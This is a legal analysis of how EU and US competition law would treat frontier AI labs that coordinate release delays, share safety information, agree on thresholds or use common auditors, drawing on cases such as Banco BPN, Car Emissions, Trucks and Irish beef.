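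The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They write that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance. The confirmation would then be Lehane's statement about the joint work. They also say the coordination had begun to take shape by July, when senior employees acknowledged in the petition the strong pressure against slowing down alone.

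The plaintiffs cite Amodei's wish for an antitrust waiver as evidence against the companies. They argue that asking for one showed the companies knew the conduct was coordination, and that going ahead without one showed intent. This treats a request for legal advice harshly, and a court may be reluctant to accept an argument that rewards companies for never asking. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption is more damaging if the work he had in mind included slowing down, but he may have meant only the evaluators.

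Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding for itself to slow down for safety. They object only to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They also accept that the companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The dispute is therefore about whether there was an agreement, and what it covered.

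Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Courts can infer one from circumstantial evidence, but companies that merely watch and copy each other have not made one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. Plaintiffs must state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' internal documents.

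Those subscribers also cited a public statement, quoting a phone company's chief executive as saying that competing in another company's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court still found their complaint insufficient.

Besides the public exchange, the plaintiffs in *Buist* can cite OpenAI's confirmation that three of the companies had been working together. That might be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, at least against those three. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker, because it depends on a public endorsement and no one has reported that the company took part in the talks.

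The defendants can argue that agreeing with an opinion is different from agreeing to restrain trade, and that none of the replies contained a term anyone could carry out. Harm would also be difficult to prove. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a commentary credited to ChatGPT, calls this the weakest part of the case, because the plaintiffs sued only days after the alleged agreement and would have to show that subscribers had already lost something measurable.

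By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, the documents may show what the labs discussed in August and September. European authorities would be interested in that whatever the American court decided.

### How much of the American comfort carries over to Europe

Felstead sorts possible pauses by how much the labs promise each other. A voluntary pause, which each lab decides on for itself under public pressure, "raises little concern" because there is no agreement. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest, since a court might treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without considering the reasons. Under an intermediate scheme, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but points out that one lab's failed test would still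 hold back another lab's product.

Felstead also doubts that a safety argument would succeed even if a court agreed to hear it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that AI may be different because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction.

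His reassurance about voluntary pauses holds in Europe for a lab that really decides alone. On this point the two systems are close.

American and European law differ more over what the labs tell each other. An American plaintiff has to show that the companies reached some common understanding. If a company discloses commercially sensitive information and a competitor accepts it, a European authority can presume that the competitor used it. A lab could therefore make every decision "voluntarily", in Felstead's sense that it promised nothing, and still have taken part in a concerted practice. An American lawyer's opinion that there was no agreement would not settle whether there was a concerted practice under EU law.

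American law may be stricter than EU law on a conditional pledge that nobody takes up. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition, even if the competitor never accepts. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, one of two publishers of the coupon booklets in American newspapers. On a call with investment analysts, Valassis's chief executive had described a minimum price the company would quote to its rival's customers and said it would go back to cutting prices if the rival did not respond in kind. Valassis settled. Only the agency can use this power, so it is not available to the consumers in *Buist*. However, Anthropic's pledge is much more like that call than Felstead's discussion of voluntary pauses would suggest. A lab would argue that Valassis was talking about prices and had no safety reason for doing so.

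European procedure also gives the labs less protection. In the United States, *Twombly* protects defendants from having to open their files because of a thin complaint. The Commission can demand documents or inspect an office without first persuading a judge that an agreement is plausible. It needs serious grounds for suspicion, and a court may check these afterwards, as the General Court did for Michelin. In the labs' case, the Commission could point to an essay that calls for coordination, replies that endorse it and an executive's confirmation of private talks. That evidence might well be enough to justify an inspection, whether or not it would prove an infringement.

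## Publishing thresholds and sharing safety information

Labs can infringe Article 101 by exchanging information, even if they never discuss delaying a model. A "standalone" exchange between competitors, meaning one that does not serve another collusive arrangement such as a price cartel, can itself be an infringement. This matters to the labs because they share safety information deliberately and often. A judgment about Portuguese banks is the best guide to what they may share.

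### Fourteen banks and their lending plans

In September 2019 the Portuguese Competition Authority fined 14 banks, including the country's six largest, a total of €225 million. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), the authority found that the banks had sent each other information every month between 2002 and 2013. It concerned home loans, consumer credit and corporate lending, and was of three kinds:

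- Credit spreads, both current and planned. A credit spread is the difference between the rate a borrower pays and the rate at which the bank itself borrows.
- Risk variables, which link a spread to each level of customer risk.
- The amount each bank had lent in the preceding month, in a detailed breakdown that was not available anywhere else.

The authority treated the exchange as a restriction by object and did not examine its effects, although it did not allege that the banks had fixed their rates or divided up customers. Most of the banks appealed, and in *Banco BPN v BIC Português* (C-298/22) the Portuguese competition court asked the Court of Justice whether a standalone exchange of information could be a restriction by object. The case number is sometimes misprinted as C-289/22 in the European Union's note to the OECD.

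The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in July 2024 that an exchange of information can be harmful to competition by its nature if the information is confidential and strategic. Information is confidential if firms on the market do not already know it, and strategic if it can reveal how a participant intends to compete, perhaps only after a recipient combines it with other things it knows. The Court regards exchanging future intentions as harmful in this way because it can remove the uncertainty on which normal competition depends. In its digest of the case, the Court adds that an authority need not show that the information could lead only to the firms acting alike.

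*Standalone Information Exchange* (Murray, 2024) lists defences that failed for the banks and that a lab would also struggle to rely on: some exchanges were only occasional, a bank needed several weeks to change its own spreads, and there was no evidence that any bank changed its price list afterwards. The Court was more receptive to benchmarking, in which firms compare their performance or methods. It accepted that competitors may have good reasons to compare the best management or production methods, but not to exchange confidential plans. That distinction would favour labs comparing how they test for biological risk, but not labs comparing launch calendars.

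The Court also considered the aim of the exchange. An exchange is a restriction by object only if, given its form and context, nothing but an anti-competitive aim can explain it. A bank has no obvious legitimate reason to tell its rivals what it will charge next month, whereas a lab has an excellent reason to warn its rivals about a new way around their safeguards. But as Murray notes, a legitimate aim does not automatically excuse an exchange. Safety would also explain the warning much better than it would explain a launch date in the same email.

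The banks ultimately avoided their fines. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) reports that the Portuguese competition court confirmed the restriction by object, but that the Lisbon Court of Appeal closed the case in February 2025 because the limitation period had expired. The Constitutional Court refused to review that ruling in August, according to Lusa's *Constitutional Court rejects complaint against bank cartel fine* (2025). These rulings do not affect the Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 101, which binds other national courts that face the same question.

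### What makes information sensitive

The European Commission's examples of commercially sensitive information include prices, costs, production capacity, customers and plans to enter or leave a market. A lab's computing capacity belongs on this list because it limits how many customers the lab can serve and how soon it can train its next model.

Information usually becomes less sensitive with age. In past cases the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical, though it has no fixed rule and looks at how long contracts or pricing cycles last in the industry. At the frontier of AI, a test result may go out of date in a few months. But under *Banco BPN*, even past information is strategic if a rival can infer future conduct from it "with sufficient precision". For example, a rival can learn nothing about OpenAI's next move from the GPT-3.5 figures in OpenAI's perplexity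 record, but the newest figures may help it estimate how strong the next model will be, though not when OpenAI will sell it.

Aggregating data is meant to hide which company supplied what, but it does this less well in an industry with few companies. Suppose three labs tell an independent body how long they intend to hold their models, and the body reports only the average, 40 days. A lab that planned 30 days can work out that the other two planned 90 between them, or 45 on average. With only two labs, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. The Commission therefore warns that even aggregated data may help companies collude in a tight oligopoly.

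Frequent exchanges are riskier because they let companies check whether the others are keeping to a common approach. However, the Commission gives more weight to the nature of the contact than to its frequency. A single call about a launch could therefore be unlawful, even though a weekly call about attacks on models might be harmless.

The effect of sharing information also depends on the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts that transparency tends to increase competition, at least where there are more than a few sellers. Frontier AI has few sellers and high barriers to entry, like the Portuguese banking markets. The labs could argue that their products and market positions change much faster than those of banks, which makes collusion harder to sustain. This argument about effects is reasonable, but it would be a weak defence for a lab that had disclosed its next launch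 date.

### Hazards and plans

For most exchanges between labs, the important distinction is between information about a hazard and information about a particular company's plans. In paragraphs 385 and 386 of its Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission treats technical issues that concern an industry in general, "such as standards or health and safety matters", as usually harmless. It also allows competitors to discuss whether equipment is suitable, but not whether a particular company plans to adopt it.

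The Commission's exception for health and safety covers only "non-confidential" issues, but labs keep their most dangerous findings confidential, with good reason. They would do better to rely on another entry in the same list, which covers non-strategic technical or scientific data that benefits consumers and does not require the data to be public. *Banco BPN* also helps, since the Court required the information to be strategic as well as confidential.

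No authority has ruled on the items below. The table applies the Commission's distinction and the Court's test to each of them.

| Item | What a rival learns about the lab's plans | Probable risk if the labs share it |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety threshold | How the lab says it will act at a given level of capability, which anyone can read | Low, unless the lab adds a private comment on how it will really apply the threshold |
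| An evaluation method | Nothing, if the method does not identify a model | Low |
| A jailbreak report (a description of a way around a model's safeguards) | Very little, if the model is already on sale | Low, but the lab should leave out its plans for the product |
| A test result on an unreleased model | How capable the next product is, and perhaps that a hold is likely | Medium to high, depending on what the rival can infer |
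| A planned launch date | When it will face a new competing product | Very high |
| The planned length of a hold | How long it has before that product arrives | Very high |

The test result is the hardest item to classify, because it may reveal a coming delay that the lab has not mentioned. The Court thought the banks' lending figures would probably reveal little in isolation, but that a recipient might combine them with other information. A court could treat the test result as strategic for the same reason. In a 2021 decision on car emissions, the European Commission also found a restriction by object in an exchange about future product characteristics that mattered to consumers.

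The lab's best answer is that a rival cannot precisely infer a release date from a failed test, because it does not know whether the repair will take three days or three months. OpenAI had Astra on sale five weeks after its test results led it to slow the work, and someone who knew only those results would have had trouble predicting that date. This answer is much weaker if the labs talk every week and the rival hears about each repair.

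### Copying a threshold and settling one together

A lab may adopt a competitor's published threshold, probably even word for word. This is intelligent adaptation, because the lab learned from a public document and made its own decision. If two labs exchange drafts and agree on a common threshold before either publishes, they have jointly decided when each will restrict its product. The published texts may look the same in both cases, so an authority would want to see the drafts.

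The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind look more like copying, or separate responses to the same research, than like agreement. They appeared over eight months and used different baselines. However, all three companies helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, two months before the first framework came out. This gave them an opportunity to discuss thresholds, but it is far from proof that they agreed on any.

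Labs may also agree on a standard openly. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, a standard normally stays outside Article 101(1) if it meets four conditions:

- Open participation. Any developer in the affected market can take part in choosing the standard. Six companies that settle a threshold among themselves, and then present it to the others, would not meet this condition.
- Transparency. Outsiders can follow the procedure in time to respond. The labs could publish the draft of a threshold, even if they had to keep some of the evidence for it secret.
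- Voluntary adoption. No lab has to comply.
- Fair access. Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This is easy for a written threshold and difficult for a set of dangerous biology questions that labs use to test models. A security check would probably be acceptable if it applied equally to every developer.

Failing a condition does not make a standard unlawful, but an authority would then have to look at its effects on the market.

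Of the conditions for standards, voluntary adoption causes the most trouble for safety. Labs could comfortably agree on how to measure a capability and what to call its levels, as long as each lab decides for itself what to do when a model reaches one. A promise that nobody will release a model above a certain level is a commitment about products, so the conditions for standards do not cover it. The "common limits" that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would combine such a commitment with a shared measure. The measure is much easier to defend, but by itself it would not assure any lab that the others will stop.

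A common threshold must also leave labs free to be stricter. The European Commission gives an example in which competitors meet to lobby on environmental rules, begin to discuss future products, and agree not to sell anything cleaner than the law requires. The Commission would treat this as a restriction by object. If labs agreed not to go beyond a shared set of safeguards, they would similarly stop competing on safety, and customers who wanted a safer model could not get one from any of them.

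Some existing frameworks, such as OpenAI's, let a lab relax its safety requirements after a less careful rival releases a model. The Commission would probably prefer that labs leave this clause out, since it advises companies to avoid announcing strategic steps that depend on what competitors do. The clause may not harm competition, because it would lead to fewer restrictions on a product. But rivals can also learn from it what would happen if they released first, which could discourage them from doing so. A lab could reduce the problem by making any relaxation depend on the total risk from all available models instead of a competitor's decision.

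### Information that reaches a rival through someone else

Labs cannot avoid these rules by using an intermediary. The leading case is the 2016 judgment in *VM Remonts* (C-542/14). According to the law firm Noerr, three Latvian companies bid to supply food to schools and other educational establishments. One hired an outside adviser to help prepare its bid, without knowing that the adviser was also working for the other two. The adviser used the first company's draft prices to set the second company's bid 5% lower and the third's another 5% below that.

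The Court had to decide whether a company is liable for what its independent adviser does. Bristows' *European court rules on competition liability for outside contracts* gives the three grounds on which it can be, any one of which is enough:

- The adviser was really acting under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew of the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the adviser, and intended to contribute to them.
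- The company could reasonably have foreseen what they would do, and was prepared to accept the risk.

Sanchez-Graells, a legal commentator, finds the last of these grounds less satisfactory than the rest of the judgment. This ground could make a company liable for misconduct it did not want. It would also be easier to use against a lab than against the first Latvian bidder, because a lab that hires a well-known evaluator usually knows which competitors the evaluator also works for.

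The intermediary may be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015), the intermediary was a Zurich consultancy that worked for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. The producers fixed prices and divided up customers. AC-Treuhand was paid to organise meetings, collect and supply sales figures, offer to moderate disputes, and encourage them to compromise. The Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two infringements.

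AC-Treuhand argued that it sold no heat stabilisers and so had no competition of its own to restrict. The Court replied that the wording of Article 101 does not limit the prohibition to companies active on the affected market. The Commission had to prove that the consultancy intended to contribute to the producers' common aims and knew about their conduct, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The Commission easily met this test because the purpose of the consultancy's services was to help the cartel.

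An evaluator that tests models for two competing labs is in a better position because it has a legitimate job. But under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators would have employee-like access, so they would probably learn about launch dates. Suppose an evaluator tells the second lab that the first lab's model failed a test and will be late. The first lab should not be liable if it prohibited such disclosures and had no reason to expect one. The evaluator might say that it only wanted to warn the second lab about a hazard, but it could have done that without mentioning the delay. The second lab would risk liability if it knew that the first lab and the evaluator wanted to align the labs' launches and it intended to contribute.

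### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs already have a formal channel for safety information. In testimony to American lawmakers in June 2026, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists three categories that the agreement covers:

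1. Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data.
2. Threats, such as information about people trying to get into or manipulate a model.
3. "Capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

By February 2026 the members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). The Forum also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use requests, which could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

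The first two categories mostly concern attacks by outsiders. Sharing them resembles online marketplaces exchanging information about sellers of counterfeit goods, which the European Commission mentions as a possible benefit of information sharing. The third category is more delicate. A general finding that models of a certain kind can now plan a cyberattack only describes a hazard, but a finding about one member's unreleased model, shared before its launch, might also reveal that the member is about to hold it back.

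The Frontier Model Forum states that its legal and technical infrastructure ensures antitrust compliance, but this is hard to assess from outside. Felstead's study of American law, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), found very few public details about how the sharing works. An authority would want to know who receives the reports, whether they name the model, and whether the people who decide on launches can read them. The Forum's own *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing.

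A competitor outside the Forum might make the opposite complaint, that it receives too little. The European Commission is concerned about information exchanges that cover much of a market and leave other companies at a serious disadvantage. In its *Insurance Ireland* case, the insurers that pooled their claims data accounted for 98% of the market. If members can fix a jailbreak weeks before Mistral hears of it, Mistral's product will look less safe simply because Mistral was told later. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. That would help, but each new recipient could leak a jailbreak, so there is a safety reason to admit them slowly.

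### Labs that test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Felstead gives this as an example of cross-red-teaming, in which one lab tries to make another lab's model misbehave.

The tests pose little competition-law risk for the two labs. The models were already on sale, so the tests revealed nothing about a future launch. Each lab could have learned a good deal by using the other's product, and customers and other competitors could read the published findings too. An authority could ask what else the labs discussed while arranging the tests, as it could with any joint project.

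The same exercise would be more useful for safety before a launch, when the developer can still change its mind. It would also carry much more risk, because the testing lab would learn how good its rival's next product was and roughly when to expect it. An independent evaluator could instead run the test and give the results only to the model's developer. The labs would lose some of the benefit, because engineers who have built a similar model may notice problems that an outside evaluator would miss.

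### A common auditor that triggers pauses

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme for responding when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers receive a notice and pause related work. They all resume only once they meet set safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers agree to pause if any of the models fails.

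In his later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead found separate contracts with an auditor easier to defend under American law than a direct agreement between the labs. A European authority would probably give that separation less weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union held the consultancy AC-Treuhand liable even though its service contracts were formally separate from the producers' promises to one another. Each lab would sign with the auditor because the other labs were signing too, which is fairly good evidence of a concurrence of wills. Once the auditor sent a notice, each lab would know that its rivals had stopped and on what condition they would start again, leaving little uncertainty about their conduct.

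A lab could more easily defend a weaker version, in which the auditor would pause only the lab whose model failed. The auditor would then send the other labs a description of the hazard and a way to test for it, without naming the lab or the model, and each of them would decide alone what to do.

In the two-lab example, if the customers are worth 3, a warning sent to both labs could give each the necessary confidence, above 50%, that the other will hold, without any assurance between them. If the customers are worth 6, greater confidence makes no difference, because releasing is always the better choice.

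The warning might still deter release by raising a lab's expected liability, since a lab that had received it could hardly claim ignorance later. If expected liability rose from 4 to 7, releasing alone would yield 6 − 7 = −1 instead of 2, so a lab would hold if it expected its rival to hold. If liability stayed at 4, only something like the full scheme would stop the labs from releasing.

### Safeguards and their cost

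The European Commission suggests several ways to make an information exchange safer. Its closest example concerns producers of essential medical products who share data to deal with shortages. A consultancy collects the data under confidentiality agreements and returns only aggregated figures. The producers may exchange more than that only if it is indispensable. They must keep records and stop when the shortage is no longer urgent. Any manufacturer of the product can join, even one outside the industry association.

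Labs could adopt much of this, but some of the measures would make the information less useful for safety:

- A trustee, meaning an independent third party, can receive reports and remove the names before passing them on. This takes time, and a researcher who does not understand a report cannot simply call the person who wrote it. A trustee that holds every lab's jailbreaks is also an attractive target for thieves.
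- Aggregation works for statistics, such as how many models failed a test. It is nearly useless to an engineer who needs to know which safeguard failed and how.
- Delay suits test results that identify a model, which a lab could share after launch. The results would then arrive too late to stop a rival from releasing a model with the same fault. Jailbreaks that work on products already in use should go out at once, and there is little competition reason to hold them back.
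- A clean team is a small group of staff who take no part in commercial decisions and may not pass on what they receive. At an AI lab, though, a serious hazard ought to influence the decision to launch. The team could tell its managers to run a particular test before release, without telling them that a competitor's model had failed it.

A competition lawyer on the call and a fixed agenda cost less, although they may make researchers reluctant to speak freely.

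These measures are least effective in an emergency involving two or three labs. Suppose one lab finds that its unreleased model can defeat a widely used security system, and believes that a rival is days from releasing a model that can do the same. It should immediately warn the rival of the hazard and share the test. It can leave out its name, the model and its plans, but the rival will probably guess who sent the warning and that the sender is not about to launch. An authority that objected would have to argue that this guess was precise enough to count as strategic information, and that the lab should have kept quiet or waited.

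## Whether a safety delay restricts competition

Even if an authority proves that two labs coordinated a delay, it must still show that the coordination restricted competition by object or by effect. The closest precedents concern diesel cars, trucks and Irish slaughterhouses.

### Object and effect

The leading case on restrictions by object is about French bank cards. The banks in the Groupement des cartes bancaires issued cards to customers and signed up shops to accept them. The group decided to charge extra fees to banks that issued many cards but signed up few shops. The Commission objected that this made it harder for new banks to compete, and the General Court agreed that the fees restricted competition by object.

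Coordination restricts competition by object only if it is harmful enough in itself that there is no need to examine its effects, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v Commission* (2014). To judge this, a court looks at the content of the arrangement, its aims, and its legal and economic context, including how the market works in practice. The Court of Justice held that the General Court had erred in finding a restriction by object in that case.

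Price-fixing meets that test because experience shows that it raises prices and cuts output. The card fees did not meet it, because a card system needs both cardholders and shops, and the fees made banks contribute if they benefited from other members' work in signing up shops. The fees might still have kept new banks out, but that was a question about effects. The banks eventually lost on that question, according to *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)* (Canapa, 2016).

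Under the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, an authority can show that an arrangement is harmful by its nature, and so a restriction by object, either from robust experience with similar arrangements or from the characteristics of the arrangement itself. Nobody has much experience with joint safety delays, so an authority would probably have to examine the labs' arrangement in detail. The lack of an earlier case would not prevent it from finding a restriction by object.

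The labs could also point to benefits for competition. These count as part of the context if the labs can prove that they are specific to the arrangement and large enough to create doubt about whether it harms competition. A safer model is a better product, so some of the benefit of a delay might qualify. Fewer attacks on hospitals would benefit the public, but that is harder to describe as a benefit for competition.

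If the harm is not obvious from the arrangement itself, the authority must show an appreciable adverse effect, actual or likely, on price, output, quality, variety, innovation or another aspect of competition. It does this by comparing the market with what would have happened if the labs had not coordinated (the counterfactual).

### Car Emissions: an agreement about tanks

The closest precedent for coordination on technology is *Car Emissions*, which the Commission decided in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution. The system could cut these emissions by 90%, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's note *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*.

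On 25 June 2009 the carmakers agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km between refills. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary, reports that they assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 km, so most of them would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres. They knew that using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better than the law required in some real driving conditions, but the driver would have to refill more often or the car would need a larger tank. At 1.5 litres per 1,000 km, a 10-litre tank lasts less than 6,700 km.

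The carmakers' agreement on tank size and range therefore also limited how well their cars could clean exhaust gas. They signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the legal standard. They also exchanged details of their models and discussed whether to launch cars that met new requirements before those requirements took effect.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies "avoided to compete on using this technology's full potential" (EUbusiness, *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning*, 2021). The Commission found that their limit on technical development, which Article 101(1)(b) explicitly mentions, was a restriction by object. The case did not involve coordination on prices, costs or quantities. According to Hornkohl and Jorna's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021), it was the first time the Commission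 had fined companies for colluding on technical development alone.

The carmakers never carried out the plan in full. The tanks they installed remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed, and in October 2014 they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that BMW put two tanks in most of its vehicles. This did not prevent the finding, because an authority does not have to show that the parties implemented a restriction by object. Two labs that agreed to delay their models but then launched on time could face the same finding.

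Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had reported the others, avoided a fine of about €727 million. The Commission used 16% of annual sales for the part of the fine that depends on duration and another 16% for the entry fee. It then reduced the fines by 20% because it had not punished this type of cartel before.

The decision is a limited precedent. The carmakers settled and acknowledged their part, so the Commission did not have to defend its reasoning against companies that denied the infringement. The Commission also accused the carmakers of delaying particulate filters for petrol cars, according to Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion*. That charge was even closer to a release hold, but the Commission dropped it for lack of evidence and never ruled on it.

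### What the carmakers could do together

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter about the rest of their cooperation. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) contains the letter, which lists conduct that the department saw no reason to investigate further. It does not bind the Commission, but the reasons are useful for the labs:

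- Minimum quality requirements for parts. Each carmaker remained free to demand more.
- A joint decision to concentrate on one type of cleaning system. Each carmaker could still develop other types and sell them.
- Shared software for dosing AdBlue. Each carmaker set it up for its own models, and the software did not appear to make the cleaning less effective.
- Common warnings that the AdBlue was running low. Customers were unlikely to choose a car because of them, and standard warnings helped people who changed cars.
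- Planning a network for refilling AdBlue. The carmakers could share the data needed to forecast demand only in anonymous, aggregated form.

By analogy, labs could probably develop a common filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, as long as each lab configures it for its own models and can add stricter filters. They could also agree on a standard format for warning users about a hazard. They would run into difficulty under competition law if they agreed that none of them would release a model until all had installed the filter.

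### Trucks: an agreement about timing

The Commission had already condemned coordination on the timing of new technology in *Trucks* (2016). MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF colluded from 1997 to 2011, and the Commission imposed fines totalling €2.93 billion (European Commission, *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel*, 2016).

EUbusiness reports that the truck makers' cartel had three parts: coordinating list prices, deciding when to introduce technology that met new European emission standards, and passing the cost on to customers. The Construction Index notes that the truck makers were not trying to evade those standards. Companies can therefore comply with every safety or environmental rule and still break competition law by agreeing on when to introduce a product.

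*Trucks* is closer to a release hold than *Car Emissions* in that it concerned dates. But the truck makers also coordinated prices, which is clearly a restriction by object, so the Commission did not have to decide whether coordinating dates alone would have been enough for an infringement. An authority seeking to condemn a joint release hold would probably combine the two cases, using *Trucks* to show that timing matters and *Car Emissions* to show that an infringement does not require a price agreement.

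### Irish beef: a joint cut in capacity

Ireland's beef processors, unlike the firms in these two cases, said that they had coordinated to solve a shared problem. In 1998 a study for the government and the industry concluded that Ireland had too many processors and that the number should fall from 20 to between four and six. Ten companies with about 93% of the market then formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS).

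Under the society's plan, the companies that stayed in business would pay others to leave. Total capacity would fall by about 25%, or 420,000 cattle a year. The companies that left would put their plants out of use, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and stay out of the Irish market for two. The rest could still set their own prices and output, but would pay a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it.

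The beef processors said they wanted to save the industry from heavy losses and make it more competitive. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice still found a restriction by object. Under Article 101(1), it made no difference if the processors only wanted to remedy a crisis and had no wish to restrict competition. They could raise that argument only when asking for an exemption. The Society withdrew its claim for an exemption before the Irish High Court ruled on it, according to *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011), a case page from Ireland's competition authority, the CCPC.

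The Irish beef judgment weakens the argument that a joint delay cannot restrict competition because the labs meant well. But the beef processors' plan was designed to make some competitors leave the market permanently and to raise the profits of those that remained, whereas a joint delay leaves every lab in business. The Court relied on a similar difference in the bank card case, where it refused to treat the fees like the Irish plan because they were not meant to drive competitors out.

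The two judgments seem to conflict on whether the parties' aims matter. Aims were irrelevant for the beef processors but part of the test for the banks. One plausible way to reconcile the judgments is to separate what an arrangement is designed to do from why the parties wanted it. The beef plan was designed to remove capacity, whatever the motive. A joint release delay can accurately be described as designed to keep a finished product from customers, as an authority would say, or to keep a hazard from the public, as the labs would say.

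How a court views the delay might depend on its terms. If each lab may launch as soon as its own model passes a test, the arrangement looks like a safety measure. If neither lab may launch until both are ready, it looks more like protection against being overtaken, since finishing one lab's model does not make the other's safer.

### How far the comparison with the carmakers goes

The case against the labs is that if two of them know neither will release a new model before June, neither has to hurry, and both can keep charging the same price for their older models. They have removed the uncertainty that makes them innovate. The arrangement's real advantages don't help the labs much. The Commission found a restriction by object even though smaller AdBlue tanks made cars lighter, which reduced fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions.

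The labs' best reply is that the carmakers agreed to do less for the public than they could, whereas labs that delay a dangerous model do more. This argument is convincing for safeguards, because a promise to protect users better than the law requires is the opposite of what the carmakers did.

The analogy to *Car Emissions* is less convincing for the delay itself. Article 101 protects competition on whatever customers value, including how capable a model is and how soon it arrives. In *Car Emissions*, cleaner exhaust was both a quality of the car and a benefit to the public, so the Commission did not have to choose between customers and everyone else. A joint delay gives the public more safety but makes customers wait longer for a more capable model, and the decision does not settle which of these effects should count for more.

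Hornkohl and Jorna conclude from the case that companies may cooperate but may not limit the full potential of any technology. Applied literally to AI, this rule would prohibit an agreement not to sell a model that can shut down a power grid. In the car case, using the technology's full potential would have made the air cleaner and harmed nobody. The rule summarizes well what the carmakers did wrong, but extending it to capabilities that are dangerous in themselves would be a mistake.

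### Floors and ceilings

The Commission accepted the carmakers' minimum requirements for parts because each company could go further. A safety floor works the same way, since every lab promises at least a certain level of protection and can compete by offering more. Under a capability ceiling, every lab promises not to build or sell a model above a certain capability level, so the labs no longer compete to exceed it.

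| What the labs agree | What each can still decide alone | Closest precedent | Probable view under Article 101(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum level of safeguards | How far to exceed it, and when to launch | The minimum requirements for car parts | Probably no restriction by object; the effects depend on who can afford to comply |
| A common launch date | Price, safeguards and how capable the model is | *Trucks* | A restriction by object is likely |
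| A ceiling on capability | Price, launch date and efficiency below the ceiling | *Car Emissions* | A restriction by object is likely, unless better safeguards let a lab go higher |
| A pause in training | Prices, and the release of models it has already trained | *Car Emissions* | Uncertain; worse for the labs if the pause covers all their large models |

The wording of a commitment does not always show whether it is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose several labs agree not to release any model that can carry out a major cyberattack unless its safeguards pass a certain test. If a good engineering team can build such safeguards in a month, the commitment is a floor, and the labs will race to pass the test. If nobody knows how to build them, it is a ceiling until someone finds out. An authority should therefore ask whether any lab could have passed the test when the labs agreed on it, and whether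 a lab that passes may launch without waiting for the others.

The limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November fall in between, because a lab could go beyond each one after reaching a milestone. The labs can still compete if they can reach the milestone at different times. If they must all go beyond a limit together, the fastest lab has much less reason to invest in safety.

A common launch date is harder to defend than a minimum level of safeguards because a date may be unrelated to any hazard. The date would be easier to defend if something outside the labs determined it, such as the day a software company expects to fix a flaw that the models can exploit.

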